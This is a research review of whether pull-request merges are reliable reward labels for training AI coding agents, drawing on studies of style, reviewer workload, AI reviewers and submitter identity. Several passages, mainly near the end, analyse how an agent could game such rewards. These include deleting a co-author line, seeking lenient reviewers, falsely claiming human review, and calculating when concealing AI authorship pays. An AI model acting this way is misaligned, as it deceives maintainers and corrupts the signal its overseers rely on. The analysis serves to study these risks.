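Maintainers say style matters to them, and two studies of human contributions tested this by comparing submitted code with the project's existing code. *Will they like this?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015) used language models, which estimate how likely each next piece of code is and give low probability to code that departs from the patterns they have learned. Rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project's code than accepted ones, and less similar changes were more likely to receive a thorough review.

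However, more experienced contributors also wrote code more similar to the project's. Maintainers may therefore have rejected some of the unusual code because newcomers wrote it, or because newcomers made more mistakes, rather than because of its style.

Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, measured the size of the effect in 50,092 closed pull requests from 117 Java projects. They checked the affected files before and after each change against 37 style criteria, such as line length and the use of tabs. A change counted as consistent if both versions broke a rule or neither did, so adding tabs to a file that already used them was not a fault.

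More inconsistent pull requests were slightly less likely to be merged. For an otherwise average pull request, one standard deviation more inconsistency lowered the estimated chance of merging from about 88% to 85%. Of the individual criteria, only tabs and line length had more than a negligible effect.

Even this small effect of style may be an overestimate. Changes that touch more files also tend to have more style inconsistency (a correlation of 0.74), and Zou and colleagues attributed the overlap between the two to style. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from reluctance to accept large changes.

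In the same model, the measured features explained 17% of the variance, and adding a baseline for each project raised this to 31%. That corresponds to an ICC of about 0.17, which supports Russo's estimate of 0.13 for humans, although the projects, years and adjustments were different.

Comparing code with its own project seems more informative than applying one set of rules everywhere. Lenarduzzi and colleagues trained models on violations of generic rules, and these models predicted acceptance no better than guessing. But the studies used different methods and projects, so the contrast is only suggestive.

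### Conventions often lead to revisions instead

Breaches of convention may have little effect on merging because contributors can fix them during review. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* examined 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025, of which maintainers merged 475. In 214 of the merged ones, somebody added commits after the first submission. The researchers classified these revisions, counting some pull requests under several headings:

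| Kind of revision | Share of the 214 pull requests |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Restructuring code | 27.1% |
| Style | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers and release notes | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |

In one case, the agent had repeated start-up code in several places, and a reviewer moved it into a shared module. In another, the revisions removed unused imports and put the rest in the right order. The table covers every later commit, so it may include changes that submitters made without being asked.

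The agent wasn't clearly worse than people at meeting a project's expectations. Maintainers merged 54.9% of the accepted agent pull requests without revisions, compared with 58.5% of accepted human ones from the same projects and authors. That difference could easily be due to chance.

All 214 revised pull requests would get a merge label of 1. The label therefore leaves out much of what maintainers teach contributors about conventions, which is in the revisions and comments.

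### How pooled data can reverse a result

Mixing pull requests from many projects and agents can make a feature look harmful when it isn't. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used a larger AIDev release with 71,677 pull requests in 6,673 repositories, up to October 2025. The study looked for a "Co-Authored-By" line, which credits an additional author in a commit message and which agents sometimes insert themselves.

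Maintainers merged 55.6% of the pull requests with this line and 77.5% of those without it, a gap of 21.8 points before rounding. When Yu and colleagues removed Codex, the gap reversed, and pull requests with the line had a merge rate 23.7 points higher. The figures for each agent, which count open pull requests as unmerged, show why:

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Have the line | Merged with the line | Merged without it |
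|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 35,521 | 82.9% | 1.2% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 23,496 | 50.8% | 89.8% | 55.1% | 13.2% |
| Devin | 6,172 | 55.1% | 95.7% | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Cursor | 4,059 | 52.4% | 84.6% | 50.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,942 | 65.4% | 78.4% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Google Jules | 487 | 58.1% | 3.3% | 62.5% | 58.0% |

Codex rarely adds the line and has by far the highest merge rate. It supplied about 89% of the pull requests without the line, so the pooled comparison was mostly between Codex and the other agents.

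The reversed gap that appears after removing Codex is also a misleading estimate of the line's effect, because it comes largely from Copilot, whose pull requests without the line are mostly drafts with a single commit. When Yu and colleagues compared only Copilot pull requests with several commits in the same repository, the gap was −1.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A model trained to predict merges made the same mistake when it had only basic features of each pull request, giving the line a negative weight (−1.09). The weight became positive (+1.44) after Yu and colleagues added features for the agent, the repository's earlier activity and the workflow. If a developer used the simpler model as a reward, a coding agent could raise its score by deleting the line from its commit messages, without improving the code.

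Comparisons between agents have a similar problem. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers merged and closed pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories up to November 2025. Maintainers merged 90% of those from Codex but only 38% of those from Devin. Devin's rate is 17 percentage points lower than in the table above, even though leaving out open pull requests should have raised it. The most likely reason is that the repositories were chosen differently.

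Acceptance also depends on the type of task. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), acceptance rates differed by 29 percentage points between types of task. Claude Code had the highest rates for documentation and new features, and Cursor had the highest for bug fixes. Comparing agents within the same repositories and types of task would be fairer, but most repositories in Russo's data had only one agent.

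### Local rules or average taste?

An agent trained on merges from many projects could learn to look up each project's rules and follow them, or it could learn what maintainers prefer on average and apply that everywhere. Either would raise its merge rate during training, but only the first would prepare it for a project with unusual rules.

Merge rewards may give an agent little reason to check a project's style. Suppose 70% of projects indent code with spaces and 30% with tabs, and the wrong choice lowers the chance of a merge from 88% to 85%, as in the estimate for one standard deviation of inconsistency. An agent that always uses spaces would already be right 70% of the time, so checking each project's preference would raise its average reward by only 0.9 points. In the projects that use tabs, a developer would need about 1,000 outcomes for each style before the gap was twice its standard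 error.

The incentive to learn a project's rules is stronger when maintainers enforce them strictly. If they close every pull request without a signed statement, an agent that never signs gets no reward from that project. Even then, it might learn to sign everywhere rather than check whether each project requires it. Preferences averaged across projects are least useful for deciding what a project's software should do. Whether a spreadsheet tool should return an empty table or stop with an error depends on what its users need, and an agent can't determine that from the habits of other projects.

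Many projects now include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with instructions for coding agents. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% of these sets of instructions contain at least one rule, and 74.4% contain rules on code conventions and quality. But the relevant rule may be in another file. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) gives the example of llama.cpp, a program for running language models. Its AGENTS.md tells agents when to refuse a task or hand it back to a person, but the rules on disclosing AI use and verifying the code are in the contribution guide and the pull request template, where an agent may not look.

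Agents follow more of these rules when a tool collects the rules for them first. He et al. built RepoNorm, which searches a repository's documents and code for rules, checks them against the evidence and gives them to the agent. They tested three models on 121 tasks. Compliance with contribution requirements, such as changelog entries, rose by 32% to 45% relative to the same models without RepoNorm. Compliance with all rules rose by only 7% to 11%. The Jinja rule was already in the repository, so the Qwen model's failure there wasn't due to missing information.

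*Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can also learn from a project's history. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, tried to reproduce 24 past changes to one company-internal repository without seeing the originals. After each attempt, it compared its code with the real change and added the lessons to a document. It then used this document for seven later tasks. The model's parameters did not change, so this was prompting rather than training.

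When the agent studied past changes of the same type as the new task, the overlap between the files it edited and the files in the real change rose from 68% to 80%. Its changes were 62% longer than the real ones, compared with 88% without the document. But two AI judges preferred its code style in 27% of comparisons and the style of the agent without the document in 38%. The document seemed to help the agent find the right place to make changes and reuse existing code, but not match the project's style. Seven tasks in one repository are too few to draw firm conclusions, and no maintainer judged the results.

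Coding agents may carry some habits from project to project. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites a finding by Hora and Robbes that agents added mocks, which stand in for real components during a test, in 36% of test commits, compared with 26% for other contributors. This could be a general habit of the agents, but developers may also give them tasks that need more mocks.

To test directly whether an agent follows a project's rules, a researcher could give it the same task in two copies of a private repository, one whose contribution guide requires tabs and whose code uses them, and the other with spaces in both. An agent that follows local rules would switch between tabs and spaces, whereas one that follows average taste would use the same indentation in both copies. Changing only the guide would then show whether the agent reads it or just imitates the surrounding code. The repository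 should be private because an agent may remember the rules of a well-known project such as Jinja from its training data.

A researcher could find out what merge rewards teach by running this test before and after training. If the agent got better at following common rules but not unusual ones, it would mainly have learned what most projects prefer. If it improved equally on both, it would have learned to follow each project's own rules. No public study appears to have done this with an agent trained on merge decisions.

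## How does reviewers' limited time affect the outcome?

Maintainers often have too little time to check a change against a project's needs and rules, which can distort the merge label in either direction. If Jonas approves a weak change after a ten-second glance, the false merge rate α rises. If he puts off reviewing a good change because he is busy, and a bot or the contributor eventually closes it, the false closure rate β rises.

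### Merges within minutes

In the curated AIDev subset, which ends in July 2025, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. Russo found that this share rose to 80% among those that received no review or comment. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. In repositories with both agent and human contributors, 9.6% of agent pull requests and 2.9% of human ones were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment.

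A developer who decides on a pull request within two minutes can't read much code in that time, but may have read it earlier. Someone who runs Codex, Cursor or Claude Code can inspect the work on their own machine and open a pull request only to record it. The differences between agents fit this explanation. Nachuma and Zibran report that Codex pull requests were merged or closed after a median of less than an hour, compared with 13 hours for Copilot and 9 for Devin, both of which submit through their own accounts. Developers also made quick decisions on their own work before coding agents existed. In data up to 2019, *Pull Request Latency Explained* (2021) found that submitters who decided on their own pull requests took a median of 30 minutes if nobody commented, while other people took 311 minutes.

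*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent pull requests in the AIDev subset. Of the 12,975 with a review, 59% had only other AI agents as reviewers. People visibly took part in 16% of all pull requests, and 28% of their comments gave the agent instructions rather than assessing the code. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so people probably looked at more than 16%.

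Busy reviewers sometimes approve changes they haven't read. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Doğan and Tüzün, who traced some "LGTM" ("looks good to me") approvals to reviewers who had no time to review a change but couldn't decline the request. The evidence that hasty merges contain more bugs is weaker. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, merges that later needed a fix had spent only slightly less time under review than the rest.

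### Unreviewed merges have become rarer

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the pull request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, close to the share for human pull requests, which was stable at about 14%. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026 for agent pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for human ones. The merges within minutes in AIDev are therefore from an early period.

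Much of this review is not independent, however. Agarwal and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed even if its own author was the only person in the discussion. If the developer who launched the agent counts as the author, this was the case for 40.1% of merged agent pull requests and 21.5% of merged human ones, on average across projects. Somebody other than the author took part in about 25% and 48%, respectively. If the agent counts as the author instead, its developer counts as somebody else, and the 25% rises to about 66%, above the 48% for human pull requests.

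Agarwal and colleagues also cite *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which found that individual reviewers approved more agent work and commented on it less over time. Both findings could be right if projects now review more of their agent pull requests but less thoroughly.

In projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, the share of agent changes with no review varied by type of work, from 69% for tests to 41% for restructured code and 25% for bug fixes. For human changes, it was between 8% and 14% for every type. If unreviewed changes have a higher α, merge labels are biased in favor of agents' tests.

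### Do reviewers pick the promising changes?

In their February 2026 study, Nachuma and Zibran modeled merge decisions in the AIDev subset. Receiving at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging, even after they adjusted for the agent and the size of the change. They suggest that reviewers focus on changes that look viable. If so, the changes that go unread because reviewers lack time are mostly the worse ones.

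The same correlation could appear even if reviewers chose pull requests at random. GitHub records an approval as a review, and many projects require an approval to merge a pull request but not to close it. Some pull requests may therefore count as reviewed because a maintainer had already decided to merge them. Comments don't count as approvals, which might be why Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for pull requests with comments.

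Reviews can also improve a change. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 agent pull requests, 30 of them merged, and attributed every merge to concrete feedback that the agent acted on. This suggests that reviewers improved these changes rather than just selecting good ones. Such exchanges were not typical, though, since Peralta and colleagues saw no visible help from reviewers in most of the merges they inspected.

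Nachuma and Zibran found that, among reviewed pull requests, those that waited longer for a first review were more likely to be merged. This doesn't fit a simple version of the selection theory either, because if reviewers went to the promising changes first, pull requests reviewed early should be merged more often. Nachuma and Zibran attribute the result to how projects set priorities. Another possibility is that many of the earliest reviews came from AI reviewers, which can respond to every pull request within minutes and don't pick the promising ones.

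*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 agent pull requests and found that projects merged 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans and 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools. This gap could arise because people choose to review better changes, but also because projects require human approval or because people give better feedback. To test the first explanation, researchers could have independent experts judge changes as soon as they arrive, then check whether the ones that attract human reviewers were already better. Until then, it isn't safe to assume that a change was bad because nobody reviewed it.

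### More submissions for the same reviewers

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners who review code. Of these, 78% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. People who feel overloaded may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also described sorting AI-written pull requests before reading them closely, and postponing those that lacked a clear purpose, evidence of testing or a person who would take responsibility for the code. A correct change with a poor description can therefore wait longer for review.

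Measured growth is more modest. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast the number of pull requests in 294 popular repositories in 2025. The actual number was 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra pull requests a week across all the repositories. Some projects had much faster growth. Kibana, a tool for exploring data, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

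The share of pull requests that projects merged was 1.06% below the forecast overall. It was 18.18% below for people who contributed only once, a drop from roughly 50% to 41%, and 3.45% below for everyone else. These estimates don't fit together well, because the overall rate can't fall less than the rates of both groups unless the mix shifts towards the group with the higher merge rate, and the mix barely changed. Afroz and colleagues forecast each series separately, so the figures are best read as rough.

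The researchers also attribute every departure from the forecast to AI, without identifying which pull requests AI wrote. They removed accounts with bot markers in their names, so they probably missed many submissions from agents that have their own accounts.

A lower merge rate could mean that submissions got worse (a lower q) or that maintainers turned away more good ones (a higher β), possibly because they were overloaded. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 71% said they were likely to close submissions unreviewed if they saw red flags, such as drastic rewrites or too many changed files. This saves time, but it also means rejecting some good large changes.

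### Why a long queue barely shows in merge decisions

Zhang and colleagues found that the number of open pull requests accounted for only 0.47% of the variance their model explained, although it should help predict merges if overload matters this much. An increase of one standard deviation lowered the odds of a merge by 18%, which would turn an 80% chance into 77%. When somebody other than the submitter decided, having more open pull requests was associated with slightly higher odds.

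The model's design hides much of the effect that overload could have. The model includes only pull requests with an outcome, so it leaves out good changes still waiting in the queue. It also controls for how long each pull request stayed open. If a long queue delays Jonas's review by a month and Mira gives up in the meantime, the model attributes the closure to the month of waiting, not to the queue that caused the delay.

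There is some evidence that pull requests wait longer when reviewers are busy. *Pull Request Latency Explained*, by the same group, modeled waiting time using information available at submission. The number of open pull requests accounted for 6.5% of the explained variance and the availability of the most active reviewers for 6.7%, compared with 46% for the length of the description and 20% for the amount of changed code. The number of open pull requests mattered appreciably only when someone other than the submitter made the decision, as expected if the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer.

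The count of open pull requests is also a crude measure of workload. The median was 6 in small teams and 77 in large ones, but large teams have more reviewers, and forgotten pull requests add to the count without taking up reviewers' time. Since the model gives each project its own baseline, it can't detect the effect of permanent overload either.

Overload could make the label much worse without changing the merge rate. In an invented example, 70% of submissions are good. In a quiet month, maintainers merge 10% of bad changes (α = 0.1) and fail to merge 10% of good ones (β = 0.1), so they merge 66% of all submissions. In a busy month they skim some changes and neglect others, which raises α to 0.45 and β to 0.25. They still merge 66%, because the increase in bad changes merged equals the drop in good ones. The slope 1 − α − β, which determines how much more reward a good change gets than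 a bad one, falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

Zhang's data also end in June 2019, well before coding agents arrived. The average number of open pull requests had already risen from 58 before mid-2016 to 174 in the final year of the data. The study is therefore weak evidence that workload does not make merge labels less reliable.

### Do AI reviewers relieve the shortage?

GitHub released an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, as a public preview in February 2025. It comments on pull requests, but a person still decides whether to merge them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares 689 maintainers who started using Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who did not, using data up to February 2026.

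After adopting the tool, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from human accounts rose by about 8% and those from bots by 5%. The human increase faded after the first month and then became a decline relative to the comparison group, while the bot increase lasted. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool adds to the maintenance burden. But maintainers may have reviewed more pull requests in the same amount of time, and the study didn't measure their hours. They may also have adopted the tool because they expected more submissions.

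At any given moment, human pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were 4.2% more likely to be merged than pull requests it had not reviewed, while bot pull requests it had reviewed were 21.5% less likely. Both were measured against the same comparison group, which included human work, so the figure for bots may only reflect that maintainers merge bots' work more slowly. Most of these bots were programs that follow fixed rules. Coding agents with bot accounts supplied only 1.7% of the pull requests, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents.

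The tool may also have changed what people submit, since human pull requests added about 14% fewer lines after adoption. A project's labels therefore come from different kinds of changes, as well as a different review process, than before it adopted an AI reviewer.

### Why labels from different months are unequal

When maintainers' attention shifts, the same label stops meaning the same thing. The following invented numbers show how this could mislead a developer who pools labels from different months:

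| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes that are good (q) | 60% | 75% |
| Good changes merged (1 − β) | 90% | 80% |
| Bad changes merged (α) | 60% | 30% |
| All changes merged | 78% | 67.5% |
| Merged changes that are good | 69% | 89% |

The June agents write better code than the February agents but get fewer merges, because maintainers have started to read the code. A scoring model trained on both months could learn to penalize whatever sets the newer code apart, such as a different style of comments. Comparing changes only within the same project and month would remove the effect of the overall drop in merges, but merges from the two months would still not be equally informative.

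The most recent labels also leave out slow decisions. Russo collected the outcomes of human pull requests in June 2026, eleven months after AIDev's records end. Of the pull requests that had an outcome by then, 8.1% would still have counted as open when AIDev's records ended. Merges tend to come faster than closures, so a dataset's final weeks probably contain too many merges, and a longer queue makes this worse.

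A developer who trained an agent on live merge decisions would add to the review queue. Each pull request the agent submits uses some of the reviewers' time, so a large training run could lower the quality of the labels it depends on.

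## Does it matter who submits the change?

A maintainer with two hundred pull requests waiting can save time by checking who sent each one. Several studies have found that well-connected contributors get more of their changes merged. Most of these studies can't show whether maintainers favor these contributors or whether they write better code.

### A better author or a more lenient reviewer?

If experienced contributors send better changes, maintainers would merge more of their work even without seeing their names. But if maintainers treat the same code differently depending on its author, the error rates α and β differ between authors and the merge label is biased.

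A maintainer can have sensible reasons for treating the same code differently depending on who submits it. Suppose 90% of a colleague's changes are good, but only 50% of changes from new accounts are. Jonas, the maintainer, takes a quick look at each change. All of the good changes pass this check, but so do half of the bad ones. If a colleague's change passes, the probability that it is good is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or 95%. For a new account, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. If Jonas merges only changes that he is at least 80% sure are good, he accepts the colleague's change and rejects an identical one from the new account.

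This rule may serve the project well, but it produces poor labels. Jonas merges half of the colleague's bad changes (α = 0.5, β = 0) and none of the newcomer's good ones (α = 0, β = 1). An agent in the newcomer's position would get a reward of 0 for every change, so it would learn nothing.

Researchers could test whether identity affects decisions by sending maintainers the same changes under randomly assigned identities. Any difference in merge rates would then come from the identity, but it wouldn't show whether the maintainers were prejudiced or were making an inference like Jonas's. To find out, the researchers could give some maintainers enough time and tests to check the code thoroughly. A track record adds little to a thorough check, so a difference based on inference should mostly disappear in this group, while one based on prejudice would remain.

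### Ties between submitters and maintainers

Most of the evidence comes from past decisions instead. Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014), in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*, modeled 659,501 closed pull requests from 12,482 projects. GitHub users can follow other users to see their public activity. Submitters who followed the person who closed their pull request had 2.87 times the odds of a merge. The odds were 1.64 times as high for submitters with direct write access, and 1.36 times as high for each standard deviation of earlier activity in the project. They were only 1.17 times as high for pull requests that included tests.

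The paper describes the first result as a 187% increase in acceptance, but this is an increase in odds. Projects merged 72.3% of these pull requests, and multiplying the corresponding odds by 2.87 gives a merge rate of about 88%.

The estimate also changes a lot depending on which other features the model includes. The odds ratio for following was 1.35 in the simplest version. It rose to 3.64 when Tsay and colleagues added the submitter's write access and number of followers, then fell to 2.87 when they added features of the project.

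Rastogi, Nagappan and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between Geographical Location and Evaluation of Developer Contributions in GitHub*, included the same feature in a model of 70,740 pull requests and found an odds ratio of only about 1.1, which would raise a 72% chance of a merge to about 74%. They excluded pull requests that submitters had merged themselves and adjusted for each submitter's past success rate, so the much larger effect in the 2014 study may partly reflect submitters' good track records.

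Unlike Tsay's team, Gousios and colleagues found that projects treat pull requests equally whether or not the submitter belongs to the core team, as Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli (2017) report in *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust*. The two results are partly compatible. Gousios and colleagues asked which features improve a prediction, and only 9.6% of the pull requests in Tsay's data came from somebody who followed the person closing them. A feature that rare can't improve the overall prediction much, even if it matters a lot when present.

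The evidence that insider status alone makes a large difference is weak. Core-team membership is far more common, so it should help predict merges if maintainers strongly favor insiders. But in the much larger study by Zhang and colleagues, it accounted for only 1% of the explained variance when someone other than the submitter decided whether to merge.

The reviewer's personality might matter too. Calefato and colleagues used the wording of emails to estimate how trusting six reviewers of Apache Groovy, a programming language, were, and then modeled their decisions on 218 pull requests. The estimated chance of a merge was 91% with a more trusting reviewer and 68% with a less trusting one. The raw merge rates were closer, at 93% and 87%, and one person made four of the five closures in the less trusting group. Six reviewers are too few to show that trust caused the difference.

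### Gender, country and perceived race

Terrell and colleagues (2017), in *Gender differences and bias in open source*, looked up GitHub users' email addresses on Google+, a social network where many people stated their gender. Their data covered about 3.1 million pull requests up to April 2015. Projects had merged 78.7% of the women's pull requests and 74.6% of the men's, with open ones counted as unmerged. Women's changes were larger on average, so a preference for small changes can't explain their higher merge rate. Among people who were neither owners nor collaborators of the project, the rates were 62.1% for women and 60.7% for men.

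The researchers looked for bias by comparing outsiders whose names and photos revealed their gender with outsiders whose profiles didn't. Merge rates were 12.0% lower for women whose gender was visible than for women whose gender wasn't. For men, the difference was 3.8%.

Discrimination could explain why the difference was larger for women, but users chose what their profiles showed. Since men whose gender was visible also did worse, people who show their name and face probably differ in other ways from people who don't. When Terrell and colleagues compared pull requests that were similar on other measured features, men's merge rate was only 1.2% higher than women's among users whose gender was visible. Men and women with neutral profiles did about equally well. By comparison, changing 20 files instead of 10 lowered the merge rate by 2.0%.

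They suggest that women in open source may be more skilled on average than men, perhaps because less prepared women leave the field earlier or never join. If so, women could face stricter review and still have a higher merge rate because their code is better. We therefore can't tell from a group's merge rate whether maintainers treat that group fairly.

Country seems to have a small effect. Rastogi and colleagues found that the odds of a merge were 1.2 times as high when the submitter and the reviewer lived in the same country. Their model's fit statistics imply that maintainers merged about 88% of the pull requests, so the higher odds would raise that to about 90%. Submitters did better with reviewers from their own country in all of the 17 countries studied except India. But people in the same country may also share a language, an employer or working hours, so the difference may not come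 from a preference for compatriots.

The submitter's own country also mattered. The odds of a merge were 1.46 times as high for submitters in Switzerland as for those in the United States, and 0.68 times as high for those in China. Rastogi and colleagues found no pattern by continent or language and have no explanation for the differences. The two country features account for under 6% of what their model explains, while the number of earlier pull requests and the past success rate account for 44%. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the features, but the gap is large.

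Researchers studying race have to guess it. *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Ethnicity* (Nadri, 2020) used software that infers ethnicity from names. Contributors perceived as White had the highest acceptance rate, although only 16.56% of the classified contributors were perceived as non-White. A later analysis by Nadri and colleagues found that submitters perceived as non-White had their pull requests accepted more often when the software placed the person deciding in the submitter's own group than when it classified that person as White.

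Nadri suspects unconscious bias. However, the maintainers may not have interpreted the names the way the software classified them, and some may have known the contributors personally. The later analysis also counted changes as unmerged if maintainers had copied them in by hand. If some groups contribute more often to projects that work this way, their merge rates would look too low.

### Changing or hiding the author's name

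Ford, Behroozi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Code Itself*, came closer to the experiment with random identities. They invented three GitHub users, Abby, Tim and Pat, whose profiles differed only in name and picture. They asked 42 students wearing eye-tracking glasses to review these users' changes to a tic-tac-toe game. Some of the changes were sound and others contained a bug.

In the 20 recordings analyzed, participants spent 57% of their viewing time on the code, 32% on technical signals (such as past contributions), and 10% on social signals (such as the submitter's name and picture). They looked at social signals more than they later remembered, so surveys of maintainers may understate how much attention these signals get.

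But the participants looked at a profile page as part of the task, and busy maintainers may never open one. Participants who looked at a picture also weren't necessarily influenced by it. With three profiles and two kinds of change, 20 people are too few to measure an effect on acceptance.

Another approach is to hide the author's identity from reviewers. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment that did this in 5,217 code reviews by 300 engineers at one company. Reviewers could often guess who had written the code, so hiding a name removes only part of its influence. Maintainers might likewise recognize an agent's work from its comments and the style of its descriptions.

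Bias may also affect how much effort it takes to get a change merged, rather than whether it is merged. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that the pushback authors received at Google varied with all four characteristics. In *Using research to make code review more equitable* (2022), Murphy-Hill defines pushback as seemingly unnecessary personal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. Murphy-Hill and Cheng estimate that pushback takes up more than 1,000 engineer hours a day at Google. If an author endures the conflict and gets the change merged, the merge label is 1, the same as after an easy review.

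### Whose name is on an agent's work?

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit pull requests through a developer's account, so the maintainer can see whether that developer has a history in the project. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so the maintainer can tell less about who is behind the work.

In the curated AIDev subset, the three agents that use personal accounts have higher merge rates than Copilot and Devin. Leaving out open pull requests, Nakashima and colleagues report rates of 71% to 86% for those three agents, about 55% for both Copilot and Devin, and 83% for humans. Using a personal account may raise the merge rate, but the agents had different tasks and projects, and developers can discard bad work before submitting it under their own names.

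Reviewers may know who requested a pull request even when a bot account submits it. For example, a maintainer who assigns an issue to Copilot knows who asked for the work. For each pull request, Russo looked for the person who launched the agent among the assignees, the co-authors and the people who had opened the linked issue. He identified someone for nearly every Copilot pull request, but for only 19% of Devin's. Devin's reviewers may still know who launched it, since developers can launch it in a team's Slack channel.

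Russo also compared the launchers of agent pull requests with the authors of human ones from the same projects, using data up to July 2025:

| Relation to the project | Agent pull requests (launcher) | Human pull requests (author) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or member | 43.8% | 27.8% |
| Collaborator or contributor | 32.1% | 67.4% |
| No formal association | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Not identified | 20.4% | 0% |

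Among the agent pull requests whose launcher could be identified, owners or members started 55%. Merge labels from this period therefore mostly reflect how projects treat agents launched by their own owners or members. A developer who wants an agent to contribute to unfamiliar projects would find few relevant examples.

The share of outsiders may be too low, though, because Russo used GitHub's own label for a person's relation to a project. If GitHub updates that label retroactively, as Dey and Mockus suspected, some of the contributors in the table were outsiders until their pull requests were merged.

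Russo estimates that the role of the person who launched the agent accounts for a tenth of the differences in rejection between repositories. This doesn't show how much a maintainer favors an owner's agent over an outsider's within the same repository, which matters more for a reward. Researchers could measure that by having owners and outsiders submit the same agent-written changes to the same projects.

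### Rules on AI-written code

Some projects have rules about AI-written contributions. The rules may ban these contributions, require contributors to disclose them, or require a person to review the code before submitting it.

Russo found such a rule in only 7 of 316 repositories, although 169 had a file such as AGENTS.md with instructions for agents. But he selected repositories with at least ten agent pull requests, so projects whose bans kept agents away could not be in the sample. The count also ends in July 2025 and may be out of date.

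Maintainers can also reject AI-written code without a formal rule. Nakashima and colleagues describe a project owner who closed a pull request and criticized its changes, which Claude Code had written. The owner wrote, "I'll name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge", and added a label with that name. The owner objected to both the changes and their origin, so it isn't clear whether they would have accepted the same code from a person.

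Nakashima and colleagues read 545 closed pull requests from coding agents and attributed only one closure to a lack of confidence in AI-written code. The true number could be higher, since they found no stated reason for most of the closures.

If a project bans AI-written code, closing an agent's pull request is not a false closure, because an informed maintainer doesn't want the change. But the same maintainer might accept identical code from a person, so a scoring model given only the code would wrongly count the closure as evidence against it. The agent should instead learn not to submit to that project. A rule requiring disclosure of AI use doesn't cause this problem, because the agent can comply and the maintainer can still accept the code.

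### What could an agent learn about identity?

An agent that submits all its attempts to a project through the same account can't learn anything about identity from its rewards. Subtracting the average reward removes the effect of a distrusted account, just as it removes the effect of a strict project. Distrust can still slow learning if maintainers close good and bad changes alike.

Pooling rewards from several accounts can skew training, just as pooling rewards from strict and lenient projects can. Suppose project owners use an agent mainly to restructure code and merge 90% of the results, while outsiders use it mainly to fix bugs and get 50% merged. Unless the developer adjusts for who launched the agent, training will reinforce what the agent does in restructuring tasks, such as renaming variables, even if its bug fixes are better.

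An agent can learn more if it controls some of the signals that maintainers use to judge a submitter. It usually writes the commit messages and the description, and it may be able to choose a reviewer. When the reward comes from live merges, training tends to reinforce a signal only if it affects decisions. A scoring model trained on old decisions can also reward signals that correlate with merges but don't affect them. It might score an agent higher for following a maintainer, unless the developer removes that information from the model's inputs.

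Some imitation of trusted submitters would be useful, since they may explain their changes clearly and know what the project needs. But an agent could also imitate the signs of trustworthiness without doing the work behind them. Some reviewers told Rahman and colleagues that they postpone AI-written changes that nobody takes responsibility for. If reviewers do this, an agent could gain by falsely writing that someone had checked the code.

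An agent could also learn to look for lenient reviewers. Calefato and colleagues suggest that contributors request reviews by mentioning reviewers who have been more cooperative in the past. This is reasonable advice for a person, but an agent that followed it across thousands of pull requests would get more of them merged without writing better code. It would also send most of its work to the most helpful maintainers.

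Concealing AI authorship could raise an agent's reward in the same way. Suppose maintainers merge 80% of an agent's changes when they believe a person wrote them and 60% of equally good ones that disclose the agent's role. Leaving out the disclosure raises the average reward by 0.2. Even if maintainers close every pull request in which they discover concealment, hiding the agent's role still earns a higher average reward as long as they discover it less than a quarter of the time, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

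It is unclear whether disclosure lowers the chance of a merge. The co-author line that Yu and colleagues studied made no measurable difference among similar Copilot pull requests, but Copilot's account name already reveals that an agent did the work. The line is more informative when an agent uses a personal account. For those agents, merge rates in Yu's data were about the same or lower with the line, but these raw figures don't adjust for the project or the task, and they leave out agent pull requests that carried no trace of the agent.

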